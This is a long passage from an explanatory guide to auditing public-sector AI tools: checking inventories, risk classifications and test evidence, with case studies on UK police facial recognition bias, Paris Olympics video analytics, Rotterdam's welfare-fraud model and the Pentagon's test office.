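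Reviewers can look for such gaps by comparing the inventory with a list of contracts, software licences and purchase orders. Searching for "AI" is not enough, because contracts tend to describe the result the agency wants and not the technology behind it, as IRS procurement officials told GAO. A contract for "identity verification" or "case prioritisation" may never mention a model. Reviewers therefore need to search for functions such as scoring, matching, transcription and anomaly detection, and then ask the manager of each contract what the product does. An IRS official who had piloted keyword searches thought them feasible, but in May 2025 the agency had no plans to review its existing contracts and had not examined thousands of contracting documents. It already had contract-management software, listed in the inventory, that could use AI to search the full text of these documents.

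Budgets are less useful for finding individual tools. The IRS estimated that the two units most involved in AI spent over $58 million on it in the 2024 fiscal year. According to GAO, this included indirect costs such as shared computing platforms, which officials can't always assign to one use. A reviewer can ask why a unit with a large AI budget has few inventory entries, but can't tell from the total which tools are missing.

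Reviewers can also check an agency's security records. According to MeriTalk, a 2026 audit by the Agriculture Department's inspector general found that 73 of 82 AI uses lacked an authorisation to operate, the formal approval a federal system needs after a security assessment. The same 73 were missing from the department's security register, so a reviewer who started from the register would have missed most of the AI uses. Two of the nine authorised uses lacked required security documents.

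Some AI use leaves no contract or register entry, such as when an employee pastes text into a free chatbot. TIGTA's *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated To Ensure the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024) recommended that the IRS identify visits to outside generative AI sites from network traffic logs and restrict further access. An outside reviewer could ask for the same logs.

An agency's inventory can stay incomplete for years. According to ExecutiveGov, GAO reported in May 2026 that the Small Business Administration (SBA) had published no inventory until that March. Between 2021 and 2023, SBA officials believed they had nothing to report. In 2024 they kept an internal list but did not publish it, citing staff turnover and a lack of documentation. That same year, Senator Joni Ernst asked why the agency had not reported certain uses when officials had publicly acknowledged using AI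 to detect loan fraud.

The SBA's inspector general reviewed the agency's progress on federal AI rules and published the results in September 2026. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the inspector general found the agency's published inventory still omitted a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic assistance loans. Bracken connects the pilot with a $300,000 contract that the SBA signed with the data company Palantir in January 2026, which federal contracting documents described as a "Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp". FedScoop also reported that GAO's May review had mentioned a pilot using SBA data to report fraud. Anyone comparing the inventory with the contract records would have had good reason to ask about the pilot.

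Similar gaps exist outside the United States. For *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations what AI they were using or developing. They reported 433 systems, about 5 per cent of which were in the country's public algorithm register. The count included only systems that organisations disclosed, so the real number may have been higher. The EU's AI Act will require public authorities to register many of the high-risk systems they use, once the postponed rules on such systems apply.

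An agency's policy may allow some AI tools to be left out of its main inventory. The IRS policy excludes AI that contractors use incidentally, AI in national security systems and AI used within the intelligence community. Tools that are too sensitive for the main inventory must go into a separate database, and the business unit must tell the IRS's chief data officer how many tools that database contains. A reviewer without permission to read those entries can at least ask for that number and compare it from year to year.

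### Checking the risk classification

Classifying a tool as high-impact requires an official to follow seven practices and complete a good deal of paperwork. Officials avoid most of this work when they decide that a tool isn't high-impact, so reviewers have more reason to check those decisions.

The dispute at the SBA was about one of these. The inspector general believed that the loan-fraud pilot met OMB's definition of high-impact AI. SBA managers disagreed, even though the model would potentially flag loans as fraudulent, according to Bracken. OMB presumes that AI used to detect fraud against government services is high-impact. One could argue in the managers' defense, as with the Line Anomaly Recommender, that people investigate the flags and make the decision. But if the possibility of later investigation were enough to overcome OMB's presumption, the presumption would hardly ever apply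 to fraud detection.

Reviewers should ask for the written reasons whenever an agency decides that a presumed high-impact tool is not high-impact. At the IRS, the records should include the official's justification, an opinion from the AI Assurance Team and a final decision by a senior board. The SBA's inspector general found that the SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses. SBA managers may still have been right about the pilot, but they hadn't checked their view against anyone else's.

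Reviewers can then compare the classification with what happens to people. They can check the staff manual for whether a clerk who disagrees with a score has to explain why, or whether the agency suspends payments while it investigates. If a caseworker has three minutes per case and accepts almost every recommendation, the model's output may be the principal basis for the decision, whatever the agency wrote in its impact assessment.

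An agency may have good reason to rate few of its tools high-impact. FedScoop reported that Treasury's January 2026 inventory listed at least 16 IRS uses related to IT, and only one was rated high-impact. That could easily be right, since a tool that summarises meetings doesn't determine how much tax anyone owes. A reviewer might more closely examine tools that help rewrite the old code behind taxpayers' accounts, because an undetected error in that code could affect many people.

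The Netherlands Court of Audit found in its 2024 survey that Dutch organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the AI systems they used, so there was often no classification to dispute.

### Following a claim to its source

Impact assessments contain many short claims that sound like findings. Reviewers pick the most important ones and trace each back to the data, noting who made the claim and how it changed between the data and the assessment.

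A hypothetical benefits agency uses a tool that scores housing claims and sends the highest-scoring ones to staff for extra checks. In its impact assessment, the agency states that the tool was "tested for accuracy across regions". A reviewer can then ask who tested the tool, which version they tested, which claims and regions the test covered, and what the results were.

The assessment refers to a slide from a project board meeting. The slide has three bars, for the north, east and south, all at about 90 per cent, and no description of the method. The slide's author took the numbers from a test report by the vendor, which the agency finds after a week of searching. The vendor had tested version 1.4 of the tool in March 2025 on 4,000 closed claims:

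| Region | Claims tested | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2,500 | 2,275 | 91% |
| East | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| South | 460 | 414 | 90% |
| Islands | 40 | 34 | 85% |

The agency has four regions, but the slide shows three because whoever made it combined the islands with the south. Together, those two regions had 448 correct out of 500, or just under 90 per cent. Combining them may have been innocent, as the islands had six errors among 40 claims, which is too few to show that the tool works worse there. But such a small sample can't show that it works equally well there either, and combining the regions kept the board from seeing that uncertainty.

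The reviewer then asks for the data file and an explanation of its columns. "Region" turns out to mean the office that handled the claim, not where the claimant lives. Since 2023 the northern office has handled all online claims from the islands, so the 40 claims listed under the islands are all paper claims. Nobody has tested the tool separately on most island claimants.

The vendor did test the tool and break down the results by region, but the evidence shows only that in March 2025, version 1.4 was about 90 per cent accurate on closed claims handled by three of the four regional offices. The reviewer would mark the original claim "partly supported", set out the narrower wording and ask the agency to test claims by home address. The reviewer can't tell from these documents whether 90 per cent is a good result.

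In practice, an agency's documentation is often incomplete. In September 2026 TIGTA issued a report that Targeted News Service lists as *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*. TIGTA interviewed IRS programme managers and data scientists and examined the documentation for five high-impact uses. Bracken (2026) reported in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* that one of the five had documents describing the testing in detail and the other four had no testing documentation.

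IRS staff told TIGTA that they had checked the quality of the data, including whether it suited its purpose. They may well have done so, but without records a reviewer can't tell what they examined, what they found or whether they ignored a bad result. Five cases are too few to estimate how common undocumented checks are across the IRS. The unit's managers accepted that better records would probably improve decisions about risk, but TIGTA concluded that they had not made record-keeping a priority. The IRS agreed to standardise and record its checks, and said it had already done so.

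### Matching documents to the version in use

In the invented example, the vendor tested version 1.4. If the agency now runs version 2.0, the vendor's test report is evidence about a version the agency no longer uses.

A reviewer can compare versions by asking staff to display the version number in the running system and looking for it in the test report, the impact assessment and the vendor's release notes. Version numbers can mislead, because a developer may retrain a model without changing the number. A more reliable check uses a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the contents of a file. Any change to the file will in practice produce a different hash. If the agency recorded the hash of the model it tested, a reviewer can later confirm whether the model in use is the same file. For a service that runs on a vendor's computers, the reviewer has to ask the vendor for an equivalent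 record.

Besides the inventory of uses, IRS policy requires an entry for each model and data set behind a deployed tool. Project teams must review these entries at least once a year and update them after changes that significantly affect the entries' accuracy, such as retraining, new data sources or a new purpose. For the model described earlier that runs about six times per tax year, a reviewer could compare the dates of the runs with the dates of the updates, and ask for an explanation if the entry had not changed for eleven months.

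When version numbers are missing, reviewers can also use dates to find problems. GAO found two entries for tools in operation that did not give a start date. Without that date, a reviewer can't tell whether the agency tested the tool before launch, as OMB requires. Similarly, if an official signed to accept a tool's risk in May and the test report is from July, the official had not seen the results.

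### Interviewing the people who built and use the tool

Documents usually describe how an agency meant a tool to work. The developers know which tests they abandoned and which data they had to patch, and the staff who use the tool know what they do when a score makes no sense. Reviewers can learn more by interviewing these groups separately and asking users to work through a recent case on screen. A caseworker might explain that everyone ignores the tool's third category because it is always wrong, which is unlikely to be in the impact assessment.

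Interviews can also explain why a record is missing. Officials responsible for unlisted tools told GAO that they knew about the IRS's AI rules but hadn't realised the rules applied to contracted tools. An auditor who had only the inventory might have suspected concealment. The officials' explanation suggested a simpler remedy, which was for the agency to tell staff that the rules cover contracted tools.

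Interviews become less useful if reviewers wait, because the staff who know a system may leave. FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models* reported on an earlier GAO review of the models that select returns for research audits. GAO warned that incomplete documentation could make it hard for the IRS to retain knowledge of how the models worked. Many staff left in 2025, and officials later told GAO that they had trouble answering questions about AI contracts because the procurement staff who knew the technical details had gone. If a developer is about to leave, the reviewer should interview them before reading the rest of the file.

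People's memories are weaker evidence than records made at the time, because people may forget or describe the normal procedure instead of what happened on the day. Reviewers should write down each important statement, ask the speaker to confirm it, and look for a document or log that supports or contradicts it. Asking questions is also a poor safeguard against officials who have decided to mislead, as the Ombudsman's experience with Robodebt shows.

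### Recording what is missing

If a reviewer can't find a test report, the agency may never have tested the tool, it may have lost or deleted the report, it may be refusing to release it, or the vendor may have it. The reviewer should record which explanation applies, whom they asked and when, and what reply they received, because the remedies differ. An agency that never tested the tool can still do so, but a reviewer needs the legal powers described in the previous section to obtain a report the agency is withholding.

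When documents for a commercial tool are missing, the usual reason is that the agency never obtained them. In 2024 federal agencies had to report for the first time whether they had model documentation and source code for their AI. According to Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems*, Customs and Border Protection and the Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport security, had no documentation on the quality of the data behind algorithms that scan travellers' bodies for threats. A reviewer couldn't have used their files to check whether the training data included people of different builds, or people who use wheelchairs or wear religious dress.

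In the inventories that Gizmodo examined, agencies identified 227 systems as likely to affect people's rights or safety. They reported having no documentation of the training and evaluation data for at least 25 of these systems, and no access to the source code for at least 105. They left the data question blank for 51 systems and the code question blank for 60. Among the systems with an answer, about one in seven lacked data documentation and over 60 per cent lacked code access. Some systems were still in development, and several departments had not yet published inventories.

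Vendors told Gizmodo that agencies can usually rely on model scorecards, short documents that describe a model's data and methods without revealing trade secrets. Cari Miller, who founded a nonprofit that works on AI purchasing, called them "not a bad starting point," but only a starting point. Miller's view seems better for high-impact tools. In the example, the reviewer could have learned from a scorecard that the vendor had tested several regions, but probably not that someone had defined a region by office.

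In April 2025, after those inventories, OMB replaced the Biden administration's requirements with its current memoranda. The IRS now tells its staff to obtain vendor documentation that explains what a model does and lets the agency track its performance. For high-impact tools, staff should require enough information to complete the inventory entry and impact assessment. These terms should help with new purchases, but they don't supply documents for products bought years ago. The policy's provision on revising existing contracts concerns only large language models and a separate rule on ideological neutrality.

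The new rules also do not establish whether the border and airport agencies have since obtained the missing records. The inspector general of their parent department reviewed the department's AI governance in early 2025. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reported that the inspector general credited the department with appointing a chief AI officer and assessing its agencies' inventories, but identified 20 areas for improvement. Better central management can help an agency request documents from vendors, but a reviewer would need the documents themselves to check the scanners' data.

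### Complete files and bad tools

A reviewer who finds every required document knows that the agency produced them, but not whether the tool works. Suppose an agency trains a fraud model on ten years of past investigations, most of them in two poor districts. It records the data source, tests the model on more cases from the same investigations, reports high accuracy and obtains every signature. Despite the complete file, the model may only have learned where investigators used to look. A careful developer may also build and test a sound tool but write almost nothing down, which could be true of some of the four IRS uses without testing documents.

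*An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit's first large review of this type, compared nine algorithms with basic requirements on governance, model and data, privacy, IT security and ethics. Three met all the requirements and six did not. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in an algorithm that predicted where and when incidents were likely. That is a serious omission, but it does not establish that the predictions were biased. Likewise, the three algorithms that met the requirements had basic safeguards in place, but that does not show they picked out the right people.

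Missing documents matter even when the tool is sound. An agency that can't show how it tested a tool can't defend the tool to someone who challenges a decision, and the next developer can't repeat the test after a change. Reviewers can therefore reasonably hold an agency responsible for incomplete documentation, provided their report doesn't describe the tool itself as inaccurate.

If oversight bodies reward complete files, agencies will get better at completing them. Staff may have filled in a form without examining the tool if the same paragraph appears in several assessments, the section on risks contains only benefits, or the assessment was written long after launch. According to Bracken, when TIGTA found gaps in the IRS's risk management, the agency promised to complete impact assessments by November 2026 for high-impact tools already in use. Those assessments may be thorough and lead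 to changes, but they can't have informed the decision to launch the tools.

Reviewers rarely have time to test every tool, but an agency's files can help them choose which ones to test. A tool that affects people's income and has a thin file is an obvious candidate. Testing a few tools with excellent files is also worthwhile, because reviewers can't otherwise tell how far to trust the agency's documents.

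## How do reviewers check test results and run tests of their own?

To find out whether a tool works, a reviewer has to check the agency's test results or run a new test. Which is possible depends largely on what the agency and its vendor let the reviewer see.

### What each level of access allows

In its 2024 recommendation *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation*, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, says outside evaluators can do some work without a developer's help. But for a comprehensive evaluation, they sometimes need documentation, data, code and models, and often need the software that surrounds a model in normal use. Many reviewers get only some of these materials.

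| Access | What a reviewer can do | What the reviewer still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of results | Learn that a test took place and see the headline figures | The method, and any results the author omitted |
| Full test report | Judge the method and compare the settings and groups the tester chose | Whether the figures follow from the individual cases |
| Case-level results | Recount the errors, regroup the cases and look at single mistakes | Whether the "correct" answers were correct |
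| Test data | Check those answers, and whether the cases resemble real ones | How the tool handles any other case |
| Ability to query the tool | Submit new cases and change one detail at a time | Why the tool gives an answer |
| Model, code and training data | Rerun the test and look for the causes of an error | What staff do with the output |

The levels don't always come in this order. A vendor may let a reviewer query its product while refusing to show any test data.

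Case-level results are often the most useful thing to ask for, because they cost the agency little and let the reviewer ask questions that the tester didn't. In the invented housing example, the vendor grouped claims by the office that handled them, which hid most island claimants among the northern ones. With only the report, a reviewer can point out the problem. With a list of the 4,000 claims that gives the tool's answer, the correct answer and the claimant's home area, the reviewer can sort them again:

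| Where the claimant lives | Claims tested | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1,900 | 1,795 | 94% |
| East | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| South | 460 | 414 | 90% |
| Islands | 640 | 514 | 80% |

The tool's overall accuracy is still about 91 per cent, but it gets one in five island claims wrong. The agency can replace names with code numbers before handing over such a list, so privacy is seldom a good reason to refuse.

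### Re-performance

In re-performance, a reviewer independently repeats an agency's test or calculation to see whether they get the same result. The easiest form is to recalculate the published figures from case-level results. A fuller form is to run the same version of the model on the same data with the same settings, and compare each output with the one the agency recorded.

Before starting, the reviewer confirms the tool's version, for instance with the hash described earlier, and agrees with the agency on how closely the results should match. An ordinary scoring model should reproduce its scores almost exactly. A chatbot may word an answer differently each time, so the reviewer has to run each question several times and compare the share of acceptable answers.

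If the vendor recorded 3,623 correct answers and the reviewer gets 3,410, the reviewer looks at the 200 or so claims that account for the difference. The vendor may have tested a different version of the tool, dropped claims with missing fields or corrected some of the data afterwards, and could have done any of these honestly. If the agency kept no test records, as with four of the five IRS tools that TIGTA examined, the reviewer has no test to repeat.

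A successful re-performance shows that the agency reported its test correctly, but the test itself may have been bad. The IRS tested the Line Anomaly Recommender on past audits, so rerunning that test would reveal nothing about returns that nobody audited. A reviewer can avoid this problem by drawing a fresh sample of cases, asking specialists to decide each one without seeing the tool's output, and only then running the tool. This takes much more work. At half an hour per case, 400 cases take 200 hours of specialists' time.

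### Questions to put to any test

Whoever ran a test, a reviewer should ask who chose the data, whether the data resembles real use, which threshold the tester set, which groups the tester compared, and whether the test included human operators. The full reports on the UK's tests of police facial recognition contain enough detail to answer most of these questions.

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, began this work by testing facial recognition systems that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police used. Science and Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) presents that study. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023), it was a black-box test, meaning the laboratory measured what the system returned for known faces and did not analyse its inner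 workings. The test material, collected in 2022, consists of photographs and street video of 401 volunteers. Most came from agencies for actors and extras, and those under 18 were police cadets. The systems searched a database of about 180,000 police custody photographs, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people.

The laboratory has since used the same material to test other companies' software, which makes the results easier to compare and saves money. But a vendor that obtained the images could tune its product to them, so a tester has to guard them closely and replace them from time to time.

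The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of version 5.5 of a program by the company Cognitec. Police use the program after a crime to compare a picture of an unknown person with custody photographs in the Police National Database. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the test database and 3,914 for people who were not. When the laboratory asked only for the closest match, the program put the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches.

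That result comes from good photographs. The light and background varied, except in the custody-style pictures, but faces were in focus and the eyes were about 200 pixels apart. Police often work with a frame from a security camera or a doorbell. The test database was also far smaller than the real one, which holds about 19 million images. A larger database contains more people who happen to look like the person in the picture. So police should expect more misses and more false matches than the laboratory found.

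The threshold matters even more. A face-matching program gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and the threshold is the score above which it reports a possible match. Raising the threshold makes the program miss more of the people it should find, while lowering it makes the program return more people who merely look similar. The table gives the laboratory's results at five thresholds. The last four columns show how often a search returned someone when the right person was not in the database.

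| Threshold | Right person found | False match: everyone | White people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The results also depend on which groups the tester compares. At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black people as a whole was 5.5 per cent, but this combined 9.9 per cent for Black women with 0.4 per cent for Black men. A tester who compared only ethnic groups, or only men and women, would have missed that the false matches were concentrated among Black women. At 0.90 the false matches disappeared, but the program found only 87 per cent of the Black people it should have found, compared with 98 per cent of the Asian people.

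The *Summary* (2025) published by the Home Office, the British interior ministry, says that at the threshold police used, the program returned the right person in over 99 per cent of searches. It adds that in "a limited set of circumstances" the program was more likely to wrongly include some groups. The *Summary* does not give the threshold, but a reader can narrow it down using the full report, which shows that the program reached 99 per cent only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. At those thresholds, at least one search in ten for a Black woman who was not in the database returned somebody else, so "limited" seems to understate the problem.

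In this kind of search, a false match puts the stranger in the database at risk, not the person in the search picture, because police may now treat that stranger as a possible suspect. The laboratory calculated who these strangers would be if police searched for people in proportion to arrests. It found that the mix of people police search for can affect who is falsely matched more than the program's bias does. Even a program that was equally accurate for every group would not spread the risk evenly if police used it mostly on one group.

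The test did not cover human operators, although the Home Office relies on them. A trained user and then an investigator must look at each possible match and seek other evidence before acting. If they catch nearly all the errors, the false match rates matter much less. Finding out whether they do requires a separate test, in which operators work through searches with known answers, including some where the right person is absent.

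According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* story, the police inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a facial recognition match was only a lead. Some made too few further checks, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the results. Users had also uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. These findings are good reason not to assume that the human check works, although the inspectors did not measure how often operators miss a false match.

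### How many trials are enough?

If a face-matching tool makes no false matches in a test, its true error rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, because at any higher rate the tester would have had more than a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error.

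Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for small p gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. A tester therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a false match to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. A single false match raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total.

The same arithmetic applies to each group separately. If only 300 of the 3,000 trials involve Black women, the upper bound for them is 3/300, or 1 per cent, which is ten times the target. Testers can also miss differences between small groups. Suppose the true error rates for two groups are 1 and 3 in 1,000. With 300 trials for each group, the tester has about a 30 per cent chance of seeing no errors in either group and reporting that both did equally well.

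The National Physical Laboratory's latest report, *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (March 2026), illustrates both problems. It covers software that compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist of wanted people. The 401 volunteers had walked past the cameras 3,988 times among ordinary crowds in London and Cardiff, on five sunny days. At a threshold of 55, which police have used in some deployments (the scale differs from Cognitec's), the software recognised volunteers on 89 per cent of their walks when they were on the watchlist.

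The software raised seven false alerts for people who were not on the watchlist. The laboratory had used a watchlist of 180,000 faces to provoke more errors than police would normally see. For a more realistic list of 18,000, it estimated one false alert for about every 5,700 times someone passed the camera. About 38,000 people went by on the busiest day of filming, so at that rate police would have stopped, or at least looked twice at, about seven people by mistake.

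Seven alerts are too few for a comparison between groups, as the laboratory acknowledged, and they came from only three people. The percentages in the report imply that one Black woman caused five of the seven. This is plausible because someone who resembles a face on the watchlist will probably resemble it again on the next walk. A tester therefore learns much less from ten walks by one person than from single walks by ten people. The 3/n rule is too optimistic here because it assumes independent trials.

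The laboratory nevertheless classed the software as equitable at a setting of 55, because its criteria treat any difference that is not statistically significant as equitable. This rule makes a smaller test easier to pass. At this setting, with a list of 18,000, the estimated rate for Black women was about 1 in 1,200. Guidance from the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, suggests that the rate should be below 1 in 1,000, but the margin of error for Black women extends well above that. Requiring the upper bound for every group to fall below the limit would be safer, though the tester would need many more volunteers.

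At a threshold of 50, ten people triggered 21 false alerts, and the difference between groups was statistically significant. With 18,000 faces on the watchlist, the estimated false alert rate for Black women was about 1 in 375, and the laboratory judged the software not equitable. It judged the software equitable with a watchlist of 1,800 faces, because a shorter list produces fewer false alerts for everyone. Whether the favourable result applies to a force therefore depends on the threshold and watchlist length it uses.

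The police service's summary, Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, mentions that the laboratory considered thresholds of 63, 55 and 50, but gives only the reassuring results for 63 and 55. Someone who read only the summary could not know how the algorithm performed at 50.

### What police and regulators did with the results

Police chiefs knew about the Cognitec findings long before the public did. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, based on internal documents, that the chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. The change greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads,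 and the council reversed the order the following month.

The complaint had some merit. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed about seven correct matches in every hundred, and the loss could be much larger with poor pictures from real cases. But many of the lost "leads" must have been wrong people, and a count of possible matches doesn't distinguish them from correct ones. To decide properly, the council needed to know how many of the lost matches would have been correct.

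The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias more than a year after the police chiefs did. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO's deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The laboratory is a capable outside tester, but the Home Office had commissioned the work and published the results on 4 December 2025. An independent test does little for independent oversight if the organisation paying for it can withhold the results for a year.

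The APCC, which represents elected police commissioners, concluded that police had been using the technology without adequate safeguards. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* noted that police were running version 5.5 of the software while Cognitec was selling version 5.9. Cognitec told the publication that its updates had greatly reduced bias. The laboratory's report covers only version 5.5, so it can neither support nor refute that claim.

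The police responded by reissuing their training and guidance to users. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate for the inspection described above and bought a replacement program from the company Idemia. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test, at some settings the new program is accurate and shows no significant difference between groups. By November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described the algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The test supports only the narrower claim in the *Summary*, which applies only if police use those settings. Forces can start to use the new program in 2027.

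The same announcement promised a new watchdog and a law requiring independent bias tests for police technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that the watchdog will monitor compliance and enforce standards. Given what happened with Cognitec, whether the law will also require forces to send test results to the watchdog promptly may matter as much as the tests.

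Essex Police went further than most forces and paid for two tests of its live facial recognition system. It commissioned the National Physical Laboratory and the University of Cambridge, in conjunction with the Home Office and the police chiefs' council, according to its *LFR Understanding the Results* (2026). The Cambridge researchers recruited nearly 200 people to walk past the cameras during a real deployment. They found that the system correctly identified about half of those on the watchlist, according to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*. Computer Weekly reported that it was significantly more likely to identify Black participants than others.

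The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The software also recognised Black men most often (94 per cent) and White men least often (86 per cent) in the laboratory's Corsight test, but the difference could have been due to chance. Conditions in Essex were evidently harder, and when a system misses half the people it should find, differences between groups can be larger. The version and settings may also have differed. Both tests are useful, since the laboratory could compare many settings under known conditions and the Cambridge team could measure how the force's own set-up worked on the day.

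The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that Essex paused its deployments before the regulator's audit, after finding possible accuracy and bias risks. By 20 March 2026 the force was ready to resume with revised policies and updated software, according to Big Brother Watch's *BBC* (2026). It believed that the update had solved the problem. A reviewer would want to see the Cambridge test repeated on the new version, since the bias in the old one was found only through a test.

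The ICO has also audited five police forces' use of the technology. It made 107 recommendations, including checks on accuracy and bias, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

### Evaluating video surveillance at the Paris Olympics

France's law for the 2024 Olympics allowed police and transport operators to try software that analyses video from public cameras, and it set up an independent committee in advance to evaluate the trial. CNIL's *What are "augmented" cameras and what are they used for?* lists the eight kinds of event the software could look for, including abandoned objects, weapons, fires, people on the ground after a fall, dense crowds and people in closed areas. The law did not allow facial recognition.

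The committee, led by the senior administrative judge Christian Vigouroux, relied mainly on interviews, visits and the operators' records. It reported in January 2025 that the software was fairly good at spotting people in closed areas but poor at spotting abandoned objects. At the national railway company, SNCF, the software raised 270 alerts for abandoned objects. Of these, 62 per cent were false, and only 21 alerts were useful to staff.

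Those figures show how much staff time the software wasted, but not how many abandoned bags it missed. An operator's alert records omit events that neither the software nor a person noticed. A committee with the right to run its own tests could have had people leave bags in stations at recorded times and counted how many the software found. Testers could stage scenes with fires and weapons in a closed station.

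The Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, reviewed the trial and concluded that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system permanently or dropping it. It noted that the police, the two transport operators and the city of Cannes all welcomed the technology, and cited the committee's view that the trial, as designed, did not infringe civil liberties. The senators thought both points favoured a longer trial. Their argument is reasonable, but users can like a tool that doesn't work very well, and a longer trial that kept the same records would leave the same gap in the evidence.

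The original authorisation expired on 31 March 2025. Parliament voted to extend it, but in April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck down the extension because legislators had attached it to an unrelated transport bill. The bill for the 2030 Winter Games then included the trial again. A report for the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, treated it as one of the issues that needed wider discussion.

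### Rebuilding Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

In Rotterdam, journalists had far more access to a tool than the French committee or even the British laboratory. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city used a model to score about 30,000 welfare recipients for fraud risk and chose those with high scores for investigation. After a long series of freedom-of-information requests, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* obtained the model, its code and the data behind it. They published their reconstruction in March 2023.

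The city had trained the model on about 12,700 past investigations, with 315 pieces of information about each person. These included plain facts, such as age, and caseworkers' impressions, such as comments on a person's appearance. The journalists ran the model themselves, compared the scores of different groups, and used invented profiles to see how changing a person's circumstances altered the score. Women, parents and people who did not speak fluent Dutch tended to score higher. The model also predicted poorly, and specialists who looked at the results thought it was little better than guessing.

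Rotterdam's audit office had warned in 2021 that the model might produce biased results, and the city stopped using it that year. The auditors could identify the risk by studying how the city had built and managed the model. The journalists had the model itself, so they could measure the effect on particular groups and trace it to particular inputs. A reviewer who could only query the model might have found the higher scores for women, but would have struggled to discover that the training data contained too few examples of some groups, or that the caseworkers' notes were unreliable.

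Even with full access, the journalists could not establish how many high-scoring people had committed fraud, because the city's records covered only people it had investigated, and investigators had not chosen all of them at random. Invented profiles also need care, because if a tester changes "male" to "female" and leaves the other 314 entries alone, the result may describe a kind of person who hardly exists. Real women differ from real men in work history, family circumstances and many of the model's other inputs. Testers therefore need to measure the average difference between real groups as well as the effect of changing a single entry.

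The city deserves some credit for releasing the material, which few public bodies do. But the reconstruction came about two years too late to help anyone selected for investigation using the model. Oversight bodies with a legal right of access could do the same work while a tool is in use.

### The Pentagon's test office

The US Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has the strongest legal position of the testers described here. The law gives the director access to all Defense Department records and data that the director considers necessary for the job. The armed services must promptly report their operational test results, and the director can send observers to both the preparations and the tests. A major weapons programme can't normally move to full production until the director has reported to Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the system works.

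In an operational test, typical military users operate the system in the field under conditions as close as possible to combat. For AI, this has a considerable advantage over a laboratory test because it also shows how people use the system. An operational test can reveal whether soldiers ignore a target-recognition program that raises too many false alarms, or trust it when they shouldn't. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. However, many AI tools reach users as software updates without a production decision, so the director's report can't delay them as it can a new aircraft.

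The armed services' own test organisations usually run the tests, while the office's director approves the plans for major programmes, observes the tests and analyses the data. The office therefore costs less than a laboratory with its own ranges and vehicles, but it still needs people who can understand a test plan and spot what is missing from it.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader) and to end its contractor support. He called the functions to be cut redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office kept its statutory right to data, but 46 people can read only part of what it is entitled to see. It once had more than 200 programmes to follow, and contractors had done much of the detailed analysis. The office surely duplicated some work by the services'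 own testers, but it existed to check those testers, who answer to the services that want the weapons.

### Objections to outside tests

A good outside test can need hundreds of volunteers or hundreds of hours of specialists' time, and agencies object that this costs too much. Few could pay for it for every tool. But the cost of a test hardly depends on how many people the tool affects. British police run about 25,000 searches a month on the national database, so one laboratory study costs little per search. Agencies can also share test material, as happened in the British tests, and reviewers can save the expensive methods for tools that can deprive someone of income or liberty. Recalculating an agency's results from its own case-level data costs very little and ought to be routine.

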